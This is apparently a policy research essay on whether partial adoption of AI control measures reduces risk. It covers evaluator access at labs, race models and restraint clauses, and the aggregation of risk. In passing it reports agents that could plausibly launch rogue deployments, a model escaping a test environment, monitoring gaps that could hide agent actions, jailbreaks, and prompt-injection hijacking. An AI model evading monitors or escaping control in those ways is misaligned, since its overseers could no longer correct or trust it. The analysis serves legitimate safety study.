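The companies that stayed could redact or anonymise their information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR disclosed all of this. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which gave METR more independence than in some earlier projects.

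This selection probably makes the industry look more careful than it is, because a company with poor monitoring has more to fear from an assessment and is therefore less likely to join and more likely to leave. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. Equally capable agents at a less careful company would probably have found it at least as easy. The conclusion is therefore also evidence about the companies that stayed out, whereas a favorable one would have been very weak evidence about them.

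Two of the four have since given assessors longer access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

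OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Apollo Research has the task closest to control. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, its team of six will spend four months checking, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only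 if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

This is less than the "employee-like access" for outside evaluators that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. The objection about Slack seems reasonable, because employees' everyday messages might show whether they follow the written rules.

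OpenAI monitors its agents, but outside testers found gaps in the monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

More companies may soon have to allow outside scrutiny. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If xAI follows through, outsiders could get some evidence about a company that has disclosed very little. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese company has signed.

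### Safeguards that come with open-weight models

An assessor inside Z.ai could not see how people use downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, but testers can check which safeguards come with the weights.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers, so the results don't reflect any extra protection on Z.ai's hosted service. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose and allowed up to 300 turns each. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models.

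SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI saw many refusals from GLM-5.2, but it used different tasks, so the results may not conflict. In CAISI's hacking tests, refusals depended heavily on wording. GLM-5.2 mostly refused when the request revealed a harmful purpose, and an attacker can leave the purpose out.

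GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document to make an agent work for them. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but less time than against closed American ones. A small firm that connects GLM-5.2 to its email without a monitor therefore has some protection against hijacking.

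GLM-5.2 refuses little, so the model itself provides no protection. It could still be under good control if its operator gave it few permissions and monitored what it did. Refusals mainly defend against users with bad intentions, and they fail if the model's own behaviour is the problem. A control measure has to work even then. Some control tools are freely available, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against plain-language rules.

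Closed models' refusals can also fail. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, both companies can still repair their models.

The rate at which a model cheats in tests also doesn't show whether its developer has adopted control measures. The rate reflects how often the model cheats when it has the chance, whereas control measures determine how many chances it gets and whether anyone catches it. A company could strictly monitor a model that cheats often, or leave one that rarely cheats unmonitored. A high rate does make control more urgent.

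### How much AI the measures cover

Control coverage is best among frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor the AI agents they use internally and have let outsiders look for weaknesses in that monitoring. Google DeepMind has made conditional commitments and took part in METR's pilot. But outsiders have tested only some of these measures, and the companies choose the testers. It seems fair to say that most frontier AI is under some control, but that nobody has shown the control would hold against a capable model trying to get around it.

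The evidence is much thinner for developers just behind the frontier. Meta has promised to assess internal risks and Z.ai has described its monitoring, but xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had disclosed no plan by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute did not assess Moonshot or Amazon, although their models led the Chinese and American open-weight fields in December.

Operators of downloadable models decide for themselves whether to add control measures, and there seems to be no count of how many do. Premise 2 doesn't depend on that count, since it requires only one operator who leaves the measures off. Because anyone can download an open-weight model, at least one operator almost certainly will. The adoption half of the premise is still unproven for the closed systems of companies that disclose little.

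The missing evidence matters more for estimating how much protection careful developers provide, because that protection shrinks as the risk from other developers' systems grows. That risk depends partly on what Moonshot, DeepSeek and xAI do with their most capable models before release, which outsiders have almost no basis for estimating.

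## Whether one developer's restraint changes what others do

Premise 1, that a control measure acts only on the deployments to which someone applies it, does not account for how other developers respond. A rival might copy a careful company's safeguards, feel less rushed because the company has slowed down, or use the time to overtake it. Partial adoption could therefore protect people more or less than its coverage suggests.

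### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the best-known formal account of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the winner's system matters. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

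A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Skill matters more when *μ* is larger. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, which can make up for any gap in skill when *μ* is 1 but often can't when *μ* is 4.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. When all teams are equally safe, a team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* for each unit it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cost is a more dangerous victory, which matters only if the team wins, with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the two balance:

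*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity mean less safety. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), where *c* is its capability, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up. This is the highest level of safety at which the runner-up would still rather lose than cut enough safety to overtake. Safety is capped at 1 in both cases.

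With *e* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information increased the danger in their model of an AI race. Teams that learn they are close to their rivals have a reason to cut corners, and published comparisons of rival AI systems could have this effect. But their model covers only information about who is ahead, and leaves out the possibility that a team might become more careful after learning that an AI system is dangerous.

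One can also use these equations to calculate what happens if one of two teams commits to full safety and the other knows it. Suppose *μ* and *e* are both 1 and capabilities are unknown. If the rival changed nothing, the risk of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%, because the careful team would usually lose. But the rival is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from an unsafe victory, and its best response is to raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. This lowers the risk to 12%, with most of the reduction coming from the change in the rival's behaviour.

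The careful team's chance of winning falls from a half to a third. If capabilities were public, it would lose every time, because the rival could always cut just enough safety to pass it. The risk would still fall from 67% to 17%. The commitment also helps less when there are more rivals. If one of five teams makes the same commitment and capabilities are unknown, the others raise their safety only from 0.2 to 0.25, and the risk falls from 80% to 75%.

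These figures shouldn't be taken literally. The model assumes that the race has one winner and that a losing team's AI is harmless, whereas under premise 3 any uncontrolled deployment could cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that rivals believe the commitment.

### Clauses that make restraint conditional

Several companies have kept the right to relax their safeguards if competitors are less careful. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found such provisions in the safety policies of at least six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

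The clauses differ a lot, and OpenAI's is one of the strictest. Before relaxing a safeguard, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was only about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind's clause covers the security of model weights, which the company may reduce if public models with similar abilities are less secure.

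This reasoning applies premise 1 to company policy. If terrorists can already download a model that helps them build a weapon, a second company achieves little by refusing to help them. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports a similar argument about national policy from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. The argument is most convincing for weight security, because there is little point in guarding a model's weights when anyone can download a model that is at least as useful.

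For other safeguards, total risk stays the same only under conditions that often don't hold. Williams and colleagues list three for misuse: attackers must know that the less protected model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. An attacker who knows only the famous model may never find the less protected one, and may lack the hardware or skill to run it. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone.

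The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. If an unsafe chatbot gives some of its users harmful medical advice, a second one will harm more people, no matter how many the first has harmed. The clause makes the least sense for loss of control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second could double the probability of an escape, and that escaped systems might exchange code or strategies.

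A company also has to judge its competitors' models and safeguards correctly. In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold, so it can hardly be sure about a competitor's model. It might also not know about the competitor's unpublished safeguards, and competition gives it a motive to assume they are weak. A company may be able to meet OpenAI's standard of rigorous confirmation for open-weight models, but probably not for the private systems of companies that disclose little.

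Safety standards could erode even if every company judged the risks correctly. Suppose five developers each carry an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. A developer that lets its own risk rise to 3% adds only about two percentage points to the total, which might look acceptable, but if all five do this, the total rises to about 14%. Standards could also erode suddenly, if all the other companies took one company's carelessness as a reason to relax at once.

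A company that relaxes its precautions may still be responsible for harm it could not have prevented alone. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops cancer after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. No single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

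A competitor can weaken the case for safety without triggering a clause. Transformer argued that DeepSeek's failure to report safety tests for v3.2 helped American companies that wanted to cut corners, because they could ask why they should not release a dangerous model if others already existed.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and the competitor clause was an exception to that commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to regular public reports on risk. Anthropic said it would still consider delaying development if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

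Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed limits, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. Competitors now have less reason to believe Anthropic's remaining promises, because a conditional promise to pause is worth little if the company can rewrite it before the condition is met.

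On the race model, Anthropic's argument is fairly strong if several rivals are close behind, because one team's restraint then changes the others' behaviour only a little. It would be weak in a race between two. The argument also assumes that pausing means falling out of the race, which may not be true of a short pause. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Dario Amodei also called for a slowdown that month, and told the Council that no company or nation could manage the risk alone. He seems to have given up only on restraint by a single company.

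### What Chinese developers did in 2026

Chinese developers showed little sign in 2025 of following American precautions. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss that July and trained a version to behave maliciously to see how much harm it could do. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. They may have tested in private. A person familiar with DeepSeek said it had evaluated its models for severe risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025).

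Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August to test and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, Axios reported, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights. The delay gave defenders a little time to fix those flaws, but the published model could still exploit others, and users soon removed its refusals.

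Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ding and Anderson reported that month. One way to do this is to leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This should last longer than training the model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing ability instead of just removing the refusal. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called the approach a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but warned that no method removes the risk completely.

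Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed in November and promised smaller versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Keeping the model closed was the most protective of these measures because outsiders can't remove safeguards from weights they don't have.

On 16 October, two Chinese ministries also proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of six of them, including AI that generates malicious code for attacking critical systems, and require licences for the other 17, including some AI that finds vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, but companies already had to register such exports in advance.

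The draft would also require licences for the core technology of the most advanced language models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three alternative thresholds: training with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, having at least two trillion parameters, or ranking in the global top ten on some measure. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that many operations, but four models, including Kimi K3, already met the parameter threshold. Because the rules exempt technology that is already public, ChinaTalk thinks they give companies a reason to publish powerful models before the list takes effect.

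Even then, the rules may not keep many models closed. China's commerce ministry plans to license open-source releases automatically, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and released models openly within a week of the announcement, the technology site IT之家 reported in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

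### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026). On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold them. The company will assess each model's potential to cause harm through cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will run these tests without its online service's filters, because downloaded copies do not include them.

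The policy has three levels, according to Inc. Russia. A model at L1 is weaker than the best open models in the relevant area, and DeepSeek can publish it after routine checks. A model at L2 matches or beats the best open models but not the best closed ones, so it needs a further assessment and approval from an ethics committee. A model at L3 matches or beats the best closed models in at least one dangerous area, and DeepSeek may publish its weights only if it can show an adequate margin of safety.

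This goes further than a two-week delay, because DeepSeek could keep an L3 model's weights private indefinitely. But the levels depend on what competitors have built, so they work much like a marginal-risk clause. A model whose abilities haven't changed can drop from L3 to L2 when closed models improve, and to L1 when another company publishes a stronger model. A model that DeepSeek considered too dangerous to publish might therefore qualify for publication months later, even if the world had no better defences against it.

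Restraint by other companies would also make DeepSeek's rules stricter. If Moonshot and Alibaba withheld their strongest models, the best open models would be weaker, so more of DeepSeek's releases would need the committee's approval.

### Talks between the United States and China

Governments could make each company's restraint depend less on what it expects its competitors to do. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue on AI and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At their Washington summit later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold another exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bessent expected the November talks to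 cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

None of this commits either country to control measures. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. His adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could neither trust China to slow down nor check that it had, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This is an example of the enmity described in the race model, and accusations of theft added to it. Less than two weeks before Bessent's announcement, three US agencies had formally accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation.

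A hotline can fail even when both sides have agreed to it. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Chinese military did not connect the US defense secretary's call to his counterpart during the 2023 spy balloon incident. The talks also cannot have caused Z.ai's delay, which came a month before them.

### Why the convergence happened

**Imitation** would help the case for partial adoption more than any other explanation, since careful developers would then be protecting people from systems they don't control. Z.ai's staged release resembled Anthropic's. DeepSeek wrote that its danger limits rest mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion, as the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) notes. DeepSeek's four areas also closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI, so it may have had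 European regulators in mind. Imitation may explain the form of the new measures but not why they came in 2026, because American companies had published safety policies since 2023 and most Chinese developers had not followed.

The timing fits state pressure better. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), Chinese officials had been privately discussing restrictions since June with companies including Alibaba and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. The reductions at Tencent and Moonshot also fit the draft export ban. Yet the government has been fairly relaxed about open weights themselves. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can stop any Chinese company from publishing a model, so officials evidently found the risks of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. DeepSeek's policy, as published, is stricter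 than anything the draft list would require of an open release.

State pressure may not be about safety either. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Beijing tends to loosen its control over technology when it feels behind and tighten it when it feels strong. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

**Commercial interest** explains Alibaba's conduct well. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba first kept a major model closed in September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that it wants to reach $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years. Publishing small models and selling access to the largest suits that plan. Commercial interest explains less about DeepSeek and Moonshot. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups use open releases to attract investors and staff,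 and that a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users themselves.

The remaining explanation is **shared evidence of danger**, and there was plenty of it. GLM-5.3's hacking abilities had surprised even Z.ai. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, and in October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become great enough to do real harm. A Chinese standards committee had also published guidance on models that deceive their evaluators or escape from tests, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

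The causes probably differ by company. Commercial interest seems enough to explain Alibaba's behavior, while Tencent and Moonshot may have been responding to both the government and the danger. DeepSeek's policy is the most likely to be a response to danger, though it is only days old and DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under it. The American companies' disclosures may have mattered more than their restraint. When Anthropic and OpenAI published what their models could do and how the models had escaped, every other developer could learn from it, including those that would never have copied a pause.

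Future decisions could separate these explanations:

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Chinese companies loosen their limits soon after American ones do, even if the models are no safer |
| State pressure | Limits follow the final export list closely, and companies outside China with equally capable open models don't adopt them |
| Commercial interest | A company withholds weights but sells the same dangerous abilities through its online service |
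| Evidence of danger | Limits follow test results in each area, including areas with no legal rule, and remain when a competitor publishes an equivalent model |

DeepSeek's first L3 model will be a useful case. If DeepSeek withholds the weights because of a biological risk that the export rules don't cover, and also limits the dangerous ability in its online service, neither state pressure nor commercial interest would explain the decision well. If it publishes the weights as soon as a competitor does, that would suggest its restraint depended on what other developers did.

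## Whether total risk is set by the least careful developer

Premise 3 holds that one uncontrolled deployment can cause a catastrophe wherever it runs. If each careless developer has only a small chance of causing one, the total risk depends on how many such developers there are, and it falls whenever one of them becomes careful. The least careful developer alone sets the total risk if that developer is certain to cause a catastrophe. This is the case in *The second system problem* by the blogger dynomight, in which a careful person builds a harmless AI and a sloppy one then builds another, which kills everyone.

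### How individual efforts combine

Economists have studied a similar problem. A public good is a benefit that everyone shares whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s contribution and *X* is the amount that everyone gets, the rules are:

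- summation: *X* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x<sub>n</sub>*
- weakest link: *X* = min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*)
- best shot: *X* = max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>n</sub>*)

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city's defences to illustrate three ways individual efforts can combine. If the strength of the wall depends on all the builders' work together, their efforts add up. If attackers can climb over the lowest point of the wall, only that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. He notes that many real systems mix these cases.

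The rule for combining individual efforts affects how much people contribute. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a public good least under the weakest-link rule, more under summation, and most under best-shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this pattern in experiments. Presumably people try harder when nobody else can make up for their shortfall. But they have no reason to do more than the least motivated person, who in Varian's model determines how reliable the system is. Varian also found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome. If AI safety follows the weakest-link rule, proliferation reduces it even if newcomers are, on average, as careful as existing developers.

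Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply all three rules to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). Research breakthroughs are best-shot, because one team's discovery can serve everyone. Shared safety standards need contributions from many developers and countries. Unsafe development is a weakest-link problem, because it could endanger everyone wherever it happens, much as a disease can spread from one country to others.

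This seems right about research. One laboratory can invent a control measure that the whole world can use, although every developer still has to apply it. But the weakest-link rule, taken literally, is too pessimistic about unsafe development. It implies that if ten developers were equally reckless, reforming nine of them would not reduce total risk.

### Adding up separate risks

Suppose developer *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of causing a catastrophe over some period, and one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that nobody causes a catastrophe is the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one, so the total risk is

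*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*).

In an illustration with invented numbers, ten developers each carry a 3% risk, and control measures cut a developer's risk to 0.3%. The total risk is 26.3% if nobody adopts control, 8.1% if eight developers do and 3.0% if all ten do. Adoption by eight developers therefore achieves more than three quarters of the reduction that full adoption would.

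The two holdouts together account for most of the remaining risk, 5.9% compared with 2.4% for the eight adopters. If one holdout adopted control, the total would fall to 5.6%. Making control perfect at all eight adopters would lower it only to 5.9%. At this stage, the careful developers could reduce total risk more by helping one holdout adopt control than by eliminating their own remaining risk.

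*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers need ways to police each other because one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, for example if a disaster turned the public against AI.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds up risk in much the same way for three laboratories in a race. He works with hazards, the rates at which catastrophes occur, because hazards from different laboratories can be added together. A cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. His main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's 75% risk, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If each laboratory contributes a third of that hazard, and one eliminates its share while the others change nothing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 60%. The laboratories in Gan's model also respond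 to each other's speed, but he still finds that restraint by one achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

### When the simple sum misleads

The result depends heavily on who carries the risk and whether failures happen together. In each row of this table, control again cuts a developer's risk to a tenth. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | None of ten adopt | Eight adopt | All ten adopt |
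|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent risks of 3% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| The same, plus 1,000 uncontrolled operators at 0.1% each | 72.9% | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Leader at 20%, others at 0.5%; leader is among the eight | 23.5% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Leader at 20%, others at 0.5%; leader is a holdout | 23.5% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| A 10% chance that every developer's risk is 30%, otherwise zero | 9.7% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
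| Risks of 3% that overlap completely | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

If a thousand people run a downloaded model, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, together they create a 63% chance of at least one, even without any risk from developers. Each person poses less risk than a developer with control measures, but there are so many of them that the developers' behaviour hardly affects the total.

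Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled an extreme version of this. If *E* people or groups can each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, civilisation survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>. The median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years, so doubling the number of people with the technology halves it. To estimate *E* for a future genetic weapon, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five articles on genetic techniques in eight years. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using such a weapon, the median survival time would be about 39 years. That estimate of *E* may be much too high, because most of these scientists could not produce and spread a weapon. Sotos notes that good defences would reduce *E*.

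The average can also hide how risk is spread across operators. A thousand operators with an average risk of 0.1% might all be slightly careless, or 999 might be harmless while one is certain to cause a disaster. In the second case, the total risk is 100% however careful the others are, so the weakest-link rule describes it well. Someone who deliberately uses a model to kill as many people as possible is closer to that one operator than a small firm that forgets to monitor an agent is.

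If only the most capable system is strong enough to cause a catastrophe, its developer's choice matters more than everyone else's combined. Gan's scenario partly fits this case. It assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, that half lasts only the final three months of an 18-month period.

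The leading developer will not necessarily be careful. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that cutting corners often helps companies compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and Boeing played down a flaw that contributed to two fatal crashes, yet both remained among the largest companies in their industries. These two examples show that reckless companies can remain leaders, but they don't show how often this happens.

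The leading developer's adoption of control measures is also decisive only while other developers' systems are too weak to cause the same catastrophe. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months, so control by the leader may mostly delay the risk.

Developers use similar training data and methods, so their systems may fail for the same reasons. In the most extreme case, a careful developer's system fails only when every less careful developer's system fails too. Total risk then follows the weakest-link rule exactly. It equals the highest individual risk, and adoption does not reduce it until the last holdout joins.

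A milder version seems more realistic, because nobody knows how hard it is to align very capable AI, and the answer is probably similar for all developers. In the table's fifth row, every developer has the same average risk of 3%, but all of that risk comes from a 10% chance that alignment is very hard. Catastrophe is less likely overall than with independent risks, because in the other 90% of cases every developer is safe. But when alignment is very hard, two holdouts are enough to create a large risk, so adoption by eight developers achieves only half of the possible risk reduction, compared with three quarters when risks are independent.

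There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some answers may have leaked into the models' training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Errors also seem to become more similar as models become more capable.

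Wrong forecasts and faulty programs are only indirect evidence about loss of control, since two models that share a blind spot would not necessarily try to escape at the same time. Shared blind spots do make it risky to assume that models will fail independently just because they come from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns against this assumption.

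Control measures can fail together too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists several events that could hit many developers at once, including poisoned training data, universal jailbreaks and malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. If eight developers used similar AI monitors, the same trick might get past all of them. Their combined risk might look small in ordinary times and then rise suddenly.

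### Is one open-weight release as dangerous as many?

Dickson claims that one powerful open model creates roughly the same global risk as many. Whether this is true depends on what causes the harm. For misuse it is mostly true, because people who can already download a capable model gain little from a second one. Companies give the same reason for their marginal-risk clauses.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for this. If a model has usefulness *q* to some actor, who would otherwise find an adequate substitute at rate *λ* per year, releasing it raises the actor's expected capability after *t* years by

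*q*e<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute for the model, and defenders take about 17 months. One year after an open release, the attackers' expected capability would be higher by about 39% of the model's usefulness, and the defenders' by 50%. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, would gain nearly all of its usefulness. But once someone has published an equivalent model, almost everyone has a substitute immediately, so *λ* is very large and the next release adds almost nothing.

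Some evidence from 2025 fits this. When OpenAI tested models on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Anyone who wanted this kind of help could already download a comparable model, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would probably have denied them little.

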